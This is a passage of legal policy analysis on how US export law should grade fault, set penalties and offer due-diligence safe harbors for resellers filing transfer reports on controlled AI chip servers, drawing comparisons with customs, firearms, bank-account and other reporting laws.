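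In *Safeco*, the Court observed that "willfully" in a civil statute usually includes recklessness, although in criminal law it generally requires knowledge of illegality. A chip law that used the word for both civil fines and prison terms could therefore set two different standards by accident.

BIS already treats recklessness as an aggravating factor when it sets civil penalties. Under its guidelines, it considers whether a company showed reckless disregard or gross negligence, failed to take even minimal care, or missed warning signs that should have alerted it. These criteria are closer to the objective account of recklessness. A BIS official said the agency plans larger penalties where red flags were present or exporters checked too little, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025).

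### What a company knows

The examples so far have treated each reseller as one person. In a real company, the salesman might know that the buyer asked for the serial-number labels to be removed, the accountant might know that a stranger paid, and the shipping clerk might know that the delivery address was a parking lot. The compliance officer who files the report might know none of this.

Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against the manufacturer Amplifier Research, pointed out that the EAR's definition of knowledge does not explain when a company knows something or whether every employee's knowledge counts. Under ordinary federal law, a company is generally responsible for what an employee knows and does within the scope of the job, if the employee is acting at least partly for the company's benefit. If the salesman knew the buyer was false and passed the name on for the report, the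 company would probably be liable for his lie.

Proving that a company knew is harder when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report cash withdrawals by a customer who used several checks at once to take out more than $10,000. The court reasoned that companies divide up information and should not escape liability by doing so. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected that approach for fraud claims against government contractors because it could make a company liable even if no individual employee was culpable.

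The D.C. Circuit's view is more convincing for lies, because three employees who each know one odd fact have not deceived anyone. The First Circuit's view suits missing reports better. If the sales team knows about 60 servers and another office knows about 60 more, the company has enough information to tell that it has passed the threshold.

Unread messages raise a similar problem. GW Thompson Law questions whether an exporter can gain knowledge from an outside tip-off that nobody may have read. A red flag letter in an abandoned inbox shows poor management but doesn't show that anyone knew of the warning, so recklessness or negligence describes the failure better than knowledge does.

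Under its penalty guidelines, BIS focuses on supervisors and managers in the business unit and on senior officers. It also considers whether the company designed a process to keep itself from knowing. A transfer rule could be more precise by requiring the person who signs the report to ask the people who negotiated the sale, received the payment and arranged the delivery. The company would then have either the relevant facts in one place or a signed statement that nobody had collected them.

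### Whether reports need a recklessness standard

The table shows which standards would reach each of the five resellers.

| Reseller | Negligence | Subjective recklessness | EAR knowledge | Criminal willfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceived | No | No | No | No |
| Careless | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gambler | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Incurious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it meant to break the law |
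| Liar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it knew that lying was unlawful |

Compared with BIS's broad definition of knowledge, a recklessness standard mainly adds the reseller that knows of a substantial risk, but not a high probability, and sells anyway. This difference is narrow but probably important in practice. A reseller that profits from doubtful sales has an incentive to remain unsure, and a one-in-four risk on each of ten large orders would send many chips to buyers who should not have them. Compared with a new statute that required actual knowledge, a recklessness standard would also cover the reseller that avoids finding out, whenever a court declined to treat willful blindness as knowledge.

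Recklessness is also easier to prove. BIS would need evidence that the reseller saw the warning signs, such as an email about the strange payment, a red flag letter or an unanswered question from the shipping clerk. It would not have to show how likely the reseller thought it was that the buyer was false, which few people write down. An objective test would require even less evidence, but it would come close to punishing carelessness as recklessness. The subjective test is better for heavy penalties, and BIS could still use the obviousness of a risk as evidence that the reseller noticed it.

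In civil law, recklessness should determine the size of the penalty rather than whether the reseller is liable. BIS could base penalties on the sale price only when a false report is reckless, knowing or willful, and cap the rest at a modest fixed amount. A reckless reseller would then risk millions of dollars, while a careless one would face a fine it could survive.

Recklessness is a poor basis for a crime with a 20-year maximum. Honest employees would have reason to refuse ordinary sales or report too many doubtful names to BIS, and willful blindness already covers the worst cases of deliberate ignorance. If Congress wants a penalty between a civil fine and ECRA's main offense, it would do better to make knowingly filing a false report a crime with a five-year maximum. Older export law had a lower criminal tier with the same maximum, alongside the tier for willful violations, as an earlier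 version of BIS's penalty rules shows. Section 1001 already makes many such lies criminal, so a new offense would mainly be useful against people who know that a report is due and deliberately withhold it.

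## How other reporting laws grade fault

A company that forgets to send the US government a required report may owe nothing, or as much as $59,114, depending on which law requires the report. The chemical weapons rules penalize only willful failures, while the civil penalty for failing to answer a foreign investment survey does not depend on fault. Congress could copy either approach for chip transfer reports or choose something in between. The table compares six existing laws.

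| What the law covers | Who reports | Civil fault standard | Civil maximum | Criminal standard | Unit of violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons declarations | Companies that make or use certain chemicals | Willful | $9,624 | Knowing and willful | Each failure to report |
| Foreign investment surveys | Companies with investments across the US border | None stated | $59,114, with a minimum of $5,911 | Willful | Probably each form |
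| Electronic export filings | Exporters and their agents | None stated | $17,412; if late, $1,740 a day up to that amount | Knowing | Each missing, late or false filing |
| Customs entries | Importers | Negligence, gross negligence or fraud | 20%, 40% or 100% of the goods' value if the error did not affect duties | None in the same section; a separate law covers false entries | Each violation, measured by the goods involved |
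| Firearms sale records and reports | Licensed dealers | Willful | Loss of the license | Knowing, for false or missing record entries | Each violation, though one can cost the license |
| Foreign bank account reports | US persons with more than $10,000 abroad | Separate tiers for non-willful and willful | $16,536 if non-willful; if willful, $165,353 or half the account balance, whichever is greater | Willful | Each report if non-willful; each account for some willful failures |

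The dollar amounts come from eCFR and, for bank accounts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty adjustment and table*. These 2025 amounts are still current because the 2026 inflation adjustment was cancelled for both Commerce and Treasury penalties, as Baker McKenzie explains. The comparison includes compliance or enforcement figures only for the laws on investment surveys and firearms. For the other four laws, it relies on the legal texts, which do not show how often the government imposes the penalties.

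### Chemical declarations

BIS already runs one reporting system that does not penalize honest mistakes. Under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, US companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare what they do with them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings* penalizes a company only if it "willfully" fails or refuses to submit a required report. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

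Under this standard, the Malaysian company that moved its servers across the road would owe nothing, and neither would a reseller that had never heard of the reporting rule. But a reseller that deliberately hid its buyer would owe at most $9,624, about a quarter of the price of one chip. The low maximum matters less for chemicals, because a chemical plant stays in one place in the United States and inspectors can visit it, while a server can be in another country by the time BIS learns of the sale.

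The penalty for obstructing inspectors is a more useful model. A company that willfully refuses an inspection faces a penalty of up to $48,119, five times the maximum for a missing report, and each day counts as a separate violation. A chip law could likewise penalize an owner for each day it refuses to let an auditor see its servers. The refusal would be deliberate, so BIS would have little difficulty proving fault.

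The chemical reporting statute also requires the administrative law judge who sets a penalty to consider the company's culpability, its ability to pay and whether it had an internal compliance program. BIS considers similar factors in export cases, but mostly under guidelines that it can rewrite. A small reseller would have firmer protection if Congress put these factors in the chip law.

### Firearms dealers

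Licensed gun dealers must record each sale and report some events to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), such as the sale of several handguns to one buyer within a few days. Like draft section 743.7, this reporting requirement adds up transfers over a period to catch bulk buying. ATF's main sanction for bad records is to revoke the dealer's license, which it can do only if it finds that the violation was willful.

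The revocation process starts with a notice listing the violations, according to ATF's *Revocation of Firearms Licenses*. The dealer has 15 days to request a hearing and can bring a lawyer, employees and documents to it. An ATF official then decides whether the violations were willful and justify revocation. A dealer that loses has 60 days to ask a federal court to review the decision.

"Willful" here covers more than a deliberate plan to break the law. The Smoking Gun, a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes a version of the test that excludes inadvertent errors on forms unless the dealer was "at least plainly indifferent" to its legal duties. Repeated inspections can provide evidence of indifference. Shooting News Weekly's *The Gun Control Industry is Still Wringing Its Hands* describes a shop near Phoenix that lost its license in 2023 after four inspections in five years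 found many violations.

BIS could use warning letters about missing transfer reports in the same way. The first letter would explain the rule to a reseller that had never heard of it. If the reseller then failed to report another sale, BIS could use the letter as evidence that the reseller knew of the duty or was indifferent to it. This would work best if the rule required the reseller to acknowledge the letter.

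The number of revocations has depended heavily on ATF policy. In 2021 the Biden administration told ATF to revoke the license of any dealer that willfully committed one of five serious violations, including selling a gun without a background check or falsifying records (The Trace, 2025). Revocations tripled in fiscal year 2022, although ATF inspected about as many stores as the year before (The Trace, 2024). In May 2025 ATF replaced the policy and told inspectors to consider all the circumstances (ATF, 2025). ATF revoked 56 licenses in 2025, down from 183 the year before, according to The Smoking Gun, which cites a ProPublica investigation.

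Even at the peak, few inspections led to a revoked license. AmmoLand's *ATF 2024 Fact Sheet Reveals Tough Year for Gun Dealers* reports 9,696 inspections and 195 revocations in fiscal year 2024, or about 2 percent. (Its count differs slightly from ProPublica's.) More than half of the inspected dealers had no violations. In fiscal year 2023, ATF issued 667 warning letters and held 166 warning conferences, according to The Smoking Gun. ATF inspected only 6.6 percent of licensees that year, according to Everytown Support Fund's *NEW REPORT*.

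These figures show that a willfulness standard can be strict under one administration and lenient under the next without any change in the statute. If Congress wants resellers to lose access to chips for telling certain lies about them, it should list those lies in the law. The figures do not show whether the threat of revocation made dealers keep better records.

A chip reseller, however, usually has no license to lose. BIS can issue a denial order, but a smuggler can register a new company for the next purchase. Congress could instead require resellers to register before they buy controlled chips, and forbid suppliers to sell to anyone unregistered. BIS could then revoke a reseller's registration, even if the reseller was abroad. It would also have to check who owned each applicant, or the same smuggler could register again under a new company.

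### Investment surveys

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles economic statistics, surveys companies about investments across the US border. *22 USC 3105* sets a civil penalty for anyone who "fails to furnish" required information and does not mention fault. The government has to ask a federal court to impose the penalty, and the court can also order the company to answer. Willful failure is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison, and company officers who knowingly take part can be punished personally.

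BEA's survey of new foreign investment is a fairly close parallel to a transfer report, because the duty to report arises when a foreign company buys, sets up or expands a US business. The company must respond whether or not BEA contacts it. According to BEA's *Supporting Statement for the BE-13 Survey of New Foreign Direct Investment*, staff also search merger databases and news articles for companies that probably owe a report, and write to them. If a company has not answered after 45 days, BEA sends another letter and, if necessary, telephones.

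BEA seems to get most of its data without fining anyone. When companies missed a different survey's deadline at the end of July 2018, BEA (2018) gave them until 28 September to respond and avoid a penalty. Alvarez & Marsal's 2020 note *BEA is Requiring US Persons to Complete Questionnaires on Foreign Investments* reports that BEA staff have said informally that they rarely invoke penalties. BEA still expects a 95 percent response rate for the new-investment survey.

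BEA measures that figure by the cost of the investments, so many small companies could ignore the survey without lowering it much. The figure is also an expectation based on earlier years, not a count of who complied. Companies have little reason to hide from BEA, which may use their answers for statistics but not for taxation, investigation or regulation. Transfer reports are meant partly to help investigators, so people have more reason not to file them, especially the people BIS most wants to hear from.

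Reminders would still help honest owners comply. BIS could ask manufacturers and large distributors for the names of their bulk customers and send those customers a short explanation of the reporting rule. Later buyers would be harder to find, since resales of used servers rarely make the news.

BEA also has companies below its $40 million reporting threshold file a shorter claim for exemption. It expects about 3,417 reports a year for this survey, including 2,727 exemption claims. If chip resellers had to file a similar short notice for sales of, say, 50 to 100 servers, BIS could spot a seller that kept selling 99 at a time. Most of the extra notices would cover ordinary sales, so the form should ask only for the parties, the date and the number of servers.

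### Export filings and the price of lateness

The electronic filing that an exporter makes before goods leave the United States has the clearest penalties for lateness, up to $1,740 for each day of delay. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for unlawful export information activities* also sets a civil penalty for a missing or false filing, with no stated level of fault required. Commerce can reduce or cancel these fines if there was no willful negligence or fraud.

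The Code of Federal Regulations treats any filing more than ten days late as a failure to file. If the same schedule applied to a transfer report due on 30 April, the maximum penalty would be $8,700 for a reseller that filed on 5 May, $17,400 for one that filed on 10 May, and $17,412 for one that filed on 20 May or never filed.

A daily fine would give BIS a starting figure for the many reporting failures where its guidelines lack one, and it would give a forgetful owner a reason to file quickly. But the fine stops rising after ten days, which removes that reason. BIS would still want a transfer report after two months, so a chip law should use a smaller daily fine that accumulates for longer.

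A low maximum fine can work under the export rules because the filing is due before the goods leave, which gives officials a chance to stop a shipment whose paperwork is missing. But a transfer report arrives weeks after a sale, and a $17,412 fine is less than half the price of one chip. *Penalties for Violations of Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, by the law firm Great Lakes Customs Law, describes late and missing filings as the most common export violation but gives no numbers.

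The criminal penalty is a better model for serious cases. Anyone who "knowingly fails to file or knowingly submits false or misleading export information" faces up to five years in prison. False transfer reports would suit a penalty close to this, between civil fines and ECRA's 20-year maximum. For missing reports, the wording leaves some doubt about whether a person must know that a filing is due or only that none has been made. A chip law should require knowledge of the duty to report, because otherwise an owner that had never heard of the rule could be committing a crime.

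A conviction also means forfeiting any interest in the goods and any property derived from the proceeds of the violation. For an expensive chip sale, forfeiture could matter far more than the $10,000 criminal fine. A reseller that has delivered its servers may no longer own them, but it may still have the buyer's money. Prosecutors would have to connect that money to the reporting violation, which would be hard if the sale was lawful and the reseller would have made the same profit had it reported.

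### Customs penalties that rise with fault

Customs law has the most carefully graded penalties of the six. Section 1592 of the U.S. Code prohibits importers from bringing in goods through a material false statement or omission that results from negligence, gross negligence or fraud. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence* defines gross negligence as actual knowledge or wanton disregard, and fraud as a voluntary and intentional violation.

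The maximum penalty depends on the level of fault and the duties the government lost. Suppose an importer misdescribes $36 million worth of servers and underpays duties by $1 million. The maximum is twice the lost duties ($2 million) for negligence, four times the lost duties ($4 million) for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods (about $36 million) for fraud. If the misdescription does not affect duties, the maximum is 20 percent of the goods' dutiable value ($7.2 million) for negligence and 40 percent ($14.4 million) for gross negligence. The maximum for fraud stays the same.

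This second scale is the relevant one for transfer reports because they don't involve duties. Of the five resellers that named a false buyer, the deceived one would owe nothing because it took reasonable care. The maximum penalty would be $7.2 million for the careless one, $14.4 million for the incurious one and probably the gambler, and $36 million for the liar. Under ECRA, all five could face the same statutory maximum of $72 million if BIS can count the sale price.

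The order is sensible, but the lower percentages are too high for chips. A reseller with a 5 percent margin would pay a $7.2 million fine, four times its profit, for one careless report about a sale that may have been lawful.

Customs law also requires the government to prove more as the accusation becomes more serious. For fraud, the government needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. For gross negligence, it must prove every element of the violation. But for negligence, it has to prove only the false statement or omission, and the importer must then prove that it was not negligent.

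This rule would work well for facts that a reseller gets from its buyer. BIS would show that the reported data center did not exist, and the reseller would have to defend itself with records of its checks, such as a site visit. The same rule could replace strict liability for missing reports. A reseller that had never trained its staff would struggle to prove that it took reasonable care, but a leasing company whose customer secretly moved the servers might succeed. Strict liability is still simpler for missing reports, especially if the penalty is small.

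Under the customs statute, clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. A computer repeating one error does not count as a pattern, so this rule would protect the clerk whose wrong address appears in all 120 rows. A chip law should have a narrower exception for mistakes of fact, because the customs version, read literally, could also excuse the careless reseller who mistakenly believed that a nonexistent data center was real.

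The other exception covers certificates of origin issued under some trade agreements. An exporter does not violate the rule if a certificate was correct when issued but later became wrong, as long as the exporter promptly notifies everyone it gave the certificate to. A chip law could use similar wording for the reseller whose March report became outdated when the buyer moved 80 servers in October. It should require the reseller to notify BIS only after learning of the move.

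Customs officials can collect these penalties more easily because imported goods pass through US customs. If an importer is insolvent or beyond US jurisdiction, the government can seize its goods and keep them unless it pays the penalty. When a reseller in Singapore sells servers to a buyer in Malaysia, the servers do not pass through US customs, so officials cannot seize them this way.

### Bittner and the unit of violation

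US citizens, residents and companies must report their foreign bank accounts each year if the accounts together hold more than $10,000. Alexandru Bittner, a dual citizen of Romania and the United States, did not know this while he lived and ran a business in Romania. He learned of the requirement after returning to the US in 2011 and filed five years of late reports. Those reports left out many of his accounts, so he hired a new accountant and filed corrected ones.

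The government did not suggest that Bittner had acted willfully. The maximum penalty for a non-willful violation was then $10,000. His five reports covered 272 accounts in total, though he had far fewer at any one time because the same account could appear in several years. The government counted each account in each year as a violation and demanded $2.72 million. Bittner argued that he had committed five violations and owed at most $50,000.

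In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with Bittner that the non-willful penalty applies to each report rather than each account. They reasoned that the law created a duty to file reports, and that a person either meets that duty or does not, however many mistakes a report contains. Congress had tied some willful penalties to individual accounts, but not non-willful ones. The government had also told people in its instructions that failing to file could lead to a penalty of up to $10,000, without saying that this amount might be multiplied by the number of accounts.

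Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, concluded that each account left out was a separate violation. She pointed out that the duty to report arises when a person "maintains a relation" with a foreign bank, and that the required details differ from account to account.

The majority's reasoning supports counting one violation for a missing report on 120 servers, since the draft chip rule also creates a duty to file a report. But the case does not settle the question for ECRA, which has no separate penalties for willful and non-willful reporting failures, so a court could not draw the same contrast. BIS could also use Barrett's argument, since each server has its own serial number and may go to a different place.

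The Court was also troubled that per-account penalties would be arbitrary. A person who failed to report one account with $10 million would face a $10,000 fine, while a person with $10,001 spread across a dozen accounts would face $120,000. As server prices fall, counting chip violations by server could produce similar results. For 110 old servers worth $20,000 each, ECRA's fixed sum would allow a penalty of about $41 million on goods worth $2.2 million.

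The Court's ruling leaves open two questions that a chip law should answer. The first is what level of fault, if any, the government must prove for a non-willful penalty. The second is whether someone who misses a deadline and later files an inaccurate report has committed one violation or two. For example, a reseller might miss the 30 April deadline and then file with a wrong address on 20 May. The law should count the two failures as one violation if the error was honest, since a second penalty could discourage late filing.

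The bank account rules also tie the penalty to the money involved only when the violation is willful. A person who willfully fails to report an account can owe half its balance, or $18 million for an account holding $36 million, while a careless person owes at most $16,536 per report. A similar gap in penalties would suit chip transfers, though the higher penalty should also cover reckless violations.

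Congress would need to choose carefully when to measure value. The bank penalty depends on the balance when the violation occurs. As the Court noted, a person who held $1 million during the year but withdrew it before the deadline would face only the fixed maximum for willful violations. A reseller has usually delivered its servers long before the report is due, so a penalty based on its remaining stock could be close to zero. The sale price would be a better measure.

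### Repeated resale and foreign owners

The bank account report tracks changes over time best, because each person must file again every year. Customs entries and export filings describe a single border crossing. Firearms records usually stop at the first private buyer, since federal law does not generally require private sellers to keep records. Under a chip law that relied only on sale reports, regulators could likewise lose track of servers after one owner failed to file.

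An annual inventory would give BIS another chance to find unreported transfers. Each owner of more than 100 controlled servers would list every server's serial number and address. The inventory would reveal the October move of 80 servers. BIS would still need transfer reports, because a smuggler could have the servers for almost a year before the next inventory was due.

Under the bank rules, a person with 25 or more accounts initially reports only how many there are. BIS should not copy this shortcut, because the owners with the most servers matter most to BIS and are also the most likely to have the serial numbers in a database already.

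An annual reporting duty would be harder to enforce against foreign chip owners than against US persons with foreign accounts. Bittner was an American citizen who had returned to the United States, but BIS may be unable to collect even a $16,536 fine from a data center company in Malaysia. BIS could instead require an up-to-date inventory before a company buys more chips, though this would be a strong incentive only for companies that planned to expand.

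## Due-diligence safe harbors for resellers

A reseller that checks its buyer carefully can still file a false report if the buyer lies convincingly. Under ECRA, it could then face the same maximum fine as a reseller that helped invent the lie. A safe harbor would protect careful resellers and give careless ones a reason to check their buyers. It could offer four kinds of protection, which would have very different effects if the address in the 120-server report proved false.

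Full immunity would prevent BIS from penalizing a reseller that had taken the required steps, whatever was wrong with its report. This would protect resellers the most, but it would also be the easiest safe harbor to abuse, because a reseller working with a smuggler could take the same steps.

A presumption of no knowledge would require BIS to treat the reseller as unaware of the lie unless BIS proved otherwise. This would help the reseller contest heavier penalties for deliberate deception, but not the basic civil penalty, which BIS can impose without proving knowledge.

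A reduced penalty would lower the reseller's fine but leave the reseller liable, so it would still have a violation on its record that could count against it later. BIS already reduces fines for companies that disclose their own violations.

A correction period lets a reseller avoid a penalty by fixing the report within a set time, even if it prepared the original carelessly. This works well for typing errors and gives BIS better data. But if the period starts on the filing date, it may end before an honest reseller discovers that the buyer lied.

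### What BIS offers now

BIS has no safe harbor for mistaken reports, having withdrawn the one it proposed in 2004.

The closest substitute for a safe harbor is BIS's "know your customer" guidance in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR. Under this guidance, companies should look for "red flags", or signs that goods may be going to an improper user or destination. Examples include a customer with little business background, a customer that declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A company that sees a red flag must ask about it. If concerns remain, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. A company that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer tells it and repeat that in the documents it files.

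A deceived reseller would certainly quote that last point, but BIS could still fine it. BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", and it wrote the guidance for rules that depend on knowledge, which civil liability for a false report probably doesn't require. The reseller could fairly object that it had only done what BIS told companies they could do.

The guidance is also stricter for AI chips than for most goods. BIS treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user of advanced computing items as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. A reseller that can't find out who will operate the data center should therefore not deliver the servers.

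BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 red flags and seven recommended checks for chip sales. Sellers should check when the customer was founded and who ultimately owns it, and obtain a signed certificate naming the end user. They should also ask the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS calls it a best practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the answers.

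Some of these red flags would fit many honest companies. One is that the customer had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the main controls began, which is true of every data center company founded since. A seller can't change that, so it has to find other evidence that the customer is legitimate. BIS doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises that no single measure is sufficient in every case and that omitting one doesn't necessarily make a company's diligence inadequate. That advice is sensible, but it means that a reseller learns whether its checks were adequate only after something has gone wrong.

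| Measure | Status | What a company gains | Does it bind BIS? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer guidance and red flags | Current, except for a red flag about part-ownership by restricted companies | Advice that it may repeat a customer's statements if it sees no red flags | No |
| May 2025 chip guidance | Current, as advice only | No promised protection | No |
| January 2025 foundry rule | In force, but narrower since November 2026 | A way to avoid treating some chips as controlled | Yes, until BIS amends it |
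| January 2026 China chip rule | Took effect on 15 January 2026 | Individual review of a license application | Yes, but only on how it reviews applications |

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the red flag suspended only until 10 January 2027, so it could return soon.

Customer checks are also becoming a legal duty. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate whether their customers have owners in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in those countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold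 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The 960 chips in the hypothetical sale would exceed it if they were Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Because the license requirement depends on knowledge, a reseller whose checks find nothing suspicious has a good defense under this rule, but those checks would not protect it from a fine for a false transfer report.

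### The foundry rule

Of the four measures, only the January 2025 foundry rule works somewhat like a safe harbor. Foundries are factories that make chips designed by other companies. BIS found that some foundry customers used shell companies or misdescribed their designs to get controlled chips made.

In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency therefore presumes that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is a controlled data center chip. The original rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

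- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or has a temporary "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted places, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

The last two routes have higher transistor limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packaging companies. In November 2026, it reduced the routes available to designers in countries that need a license for AI chips.

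BIS decided that a customer's word was not enough to establish what a chip could do. It accepts a packager's word because the packager handles the finished chip and can work out how many transistors it contains. A transfer report could apply the same principle to a server's location by having an independent auditor vouch for it.

The foundry rule itself would not help a server reseller. It mostly concerns chips on their way from a foundry to a designer or packager, and its presumption doesn't apply to items already classified under ECCN 4A090, the category in the draft reporting rule. Companies on the rule's approved lists must promptly report any material change in the information they gave, and BIS can suspend or revoke their approval.

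### Customer checks under the January 2026 China rule

BIS attached its most detailed customer checks to licenses for China. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to export chips roughly on the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists what the exporter must certify to qualify.

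The buyer must have rigorous procedures for vetting its own customers and must keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must name any intended remote users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also describe the site's security. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips and confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory may not have financial ties to the exporter or the end user.

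The outside check covers only the chips. No independent party has to confirm that the buyer really vets its customers, which is much harder to verify than a chip's performance. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that once chips are imported into a country where the US has little power to investigate, companies can redirect them and hide the real beneficiary behind shell companies. A safe harbor for transfer reports should instead require an independent check of the buyer and the site.

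Meeting the conditions also doesn't protect the exporter if something goes wrong. It only qualifies the exporter for an individual review, which can still end in refusal. Morgan Lewis warns that in recent enforcement cases, a buyer's signed promises did not outweigh red flags suggesting the promises were false.

### Correction and disclosure in two other laws

The Corporate Transparency Act, 31 U.S.C. 5336, originally required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. A company that files an inaccurate report can avoid a penalty by voluntarily and promptly correcting it within 90 days of filing. This protection excludes anyone who knew the report was wrong and filed it to evade the law. Few companies need the protection now, because in March 2025 Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there must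 still report.

The window would matter more under ECRA than under the Corporate Transparency Act, because ECRA probably penalizes honest mistakes, while the Corporate Transparency Act penalizes only willful violations.

However, a chip law should start the correction window on the day the reseller learned of the error, or should have learned of it, rather than on the filing date. If a 90-day window ran from a filing on 30 April, it would close on 29 July. The reseller could correct a miscopied serial number by then, but it might not discover a false buyer until a repair request arrived in September.

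Customs law requires importers to use "reasonable care" when they declare goods, and an importer that does so is not negligent. An importer that breaks the rules can still reduce its penalty by making a "prior disclosure", which means reporting the violation before a formal investigation begins or before learning of one. If a false declaration on $36 million worth of servers did not affect duties, prior disclosure would cut the maximum penalty for negligence from $7.2 million to nothing, and for fraud from about $36 million to $3.6 million.

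Tying the discount to fault makes sense, but forgiving negligence completely would be too generous for chips, because BIS may never recover a server that has gone to China, whereas an importer that underpaid duties can repay them. A careless reseller that confesses should get a lower fine, and only a careful one should owe nothing.

### A model safe harbor

A workable safe harbor would combine two of the four kinds of protection and add a third for late reports. It would presume that the reseller took reasonable care over facts supplied by the buyer, and it would give the reseller time to correct honest errors of any kind. Under the split standard, which applies negligence to second-hand facts, the reseller would face no civil liability unless BIS rebutted the presumption. If BIS kept strict liability for the whole report, the rule would have to excuse the reseller expressly. The safe harbor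 would not cover a reseller that never filed or a sale that lacked a required license.

BIS could adopt such a safe harbor for its own civil penalties. Only Congress could make it bind the Justice Department, but a reseller that honestly qualified would face little risk of prosecution because criminal penalties require a willful violation.

To qualify, the reseller would first verify the buyer by checking its registration and founding date, tracing its owners up to the ultimate parent, and screening them all against the US government's restricted-party lists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest automated screening services, but warn that a service with incomplete data can miss a well-hidden owner. The reseller should therefore keep a copy of the ownership records, since a clean search result doesn't show what the service checked.

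The reseller would then verify the site. At about 10 kilowatts each, 120 servers need roughly 1.2 megawatts of power, plus cooling. The reseller can ask for the electricity contract and confirm with the building's operator that the buyer has rented the space. A visit before the sale can show only that there is room for the servers, so an independent auditor should check again after delivery and before the report is due. The auditor would pick serial numbers at random from the draft report and ask to see those machines running. If 12 of the 120 servers were missing, a random check of 20 would have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one.

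Next, the reseller would resolve every red flag in writing before delivering the servers. The note should identify the red flag, the evidence that resolved it and the person who decided. Whenever possible, the evidence should come from a source other than the buyer. Red flags that appear only after delivery need a deadline. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a precedent, a December 2024 export rule on high-bandwidth memory that required companies to report certain red flags they had not resolved within 60 days. Ten days would be more reasonable for servers, because a buyer can load them onto a truck in an afternoon.

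The sales contract would require the buyer to notify the reseller before moving or reselling the servers, and to include the same term in its own resale contracts. BIS already recommends that buyers pass export rules down the supply chain. Morrison Foerster also suggests audit rights, rights to suspend or end the contract, and a duty to cooperate with government checks. The right to end the contract gives the reseller little leverage once the buyer has paid and has the servers, so the reseller would be in a stronger position if it could also withhold warranty repairs, spare parts and technical support.

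The reseller would keep all of this in one dated file for as long as BIS can bring a case, generally five years. It would file the transfer report on time, with a one-page summary of its checks. The summary would stop the reseller from inventing checks later and show BIS which reports relied on an independent visit. The reseller would correct any error in the report within 30 days of learning of it.

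A reseller should lose the protection for a false report if it:

- knew that the report was false, or saw a serious risk that it was and filed anyway
- delivered the servers with a red flag unresolved, or told its staff not to ask questions
- forged, backdated or destroyed records, or refused to show them to BIS
- learned of an error and didn't correct it in time

Small defects in the due-diligence file, such as a missing signature, should not cancel the whole safe harbor. If they could, resellers would spend their money on perfecting the paperwork instead of visiting the data center.

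Late reports need a more graduated rule. A reseller that filed a week late would pay a small fine for the delay but keep its protection from liability for the buyer's lies. This would also suit the Malaysian company that moved its own servers across the road. A safe harbor based on customer checks would not help that company, because it had no buyer to investigate. It needs a chance to file late, at little or no cost, once it learns of the reporting requirement.

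### An honest reseller and a careless one

Suppose two resellers each sell 120 servers to a front company that has lent its name to a buyer in China. The honest one finds that the company is two years old and has a plausible owner. The company has never bought AI chips before, which is a red flag, so the reseller confirms the company's lease and power supply with the data center and calls two of the company's existing customers. On 14 April, an auditor sees 20 randomly chosen servers running. The reseller files its transfer report on 28 April, naming the front company as the owner and end user.

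In June, an engineer at an unknown Chinese company asks the reseller to repair one of the servers. The reseller stops all support, asks the buyer for an explanation and gets none. It tells BIS within ten days. The reseller's earlier transfer report had named a false end user, but it would owe no penalty under the model. BIS would learn of the diversion months earlier than it might have otherwise.

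The careless reseller's buyer is also a three-week-old company with no data center, but this reseller accepts a signed end-user certificate and checks nothing. It too files its report on 28 April, and the report looks just as good except for the nearly empty summary of checks. The reseller gets no presumption of reasonable care, so it would be liable for negligence and pay a modest fine.

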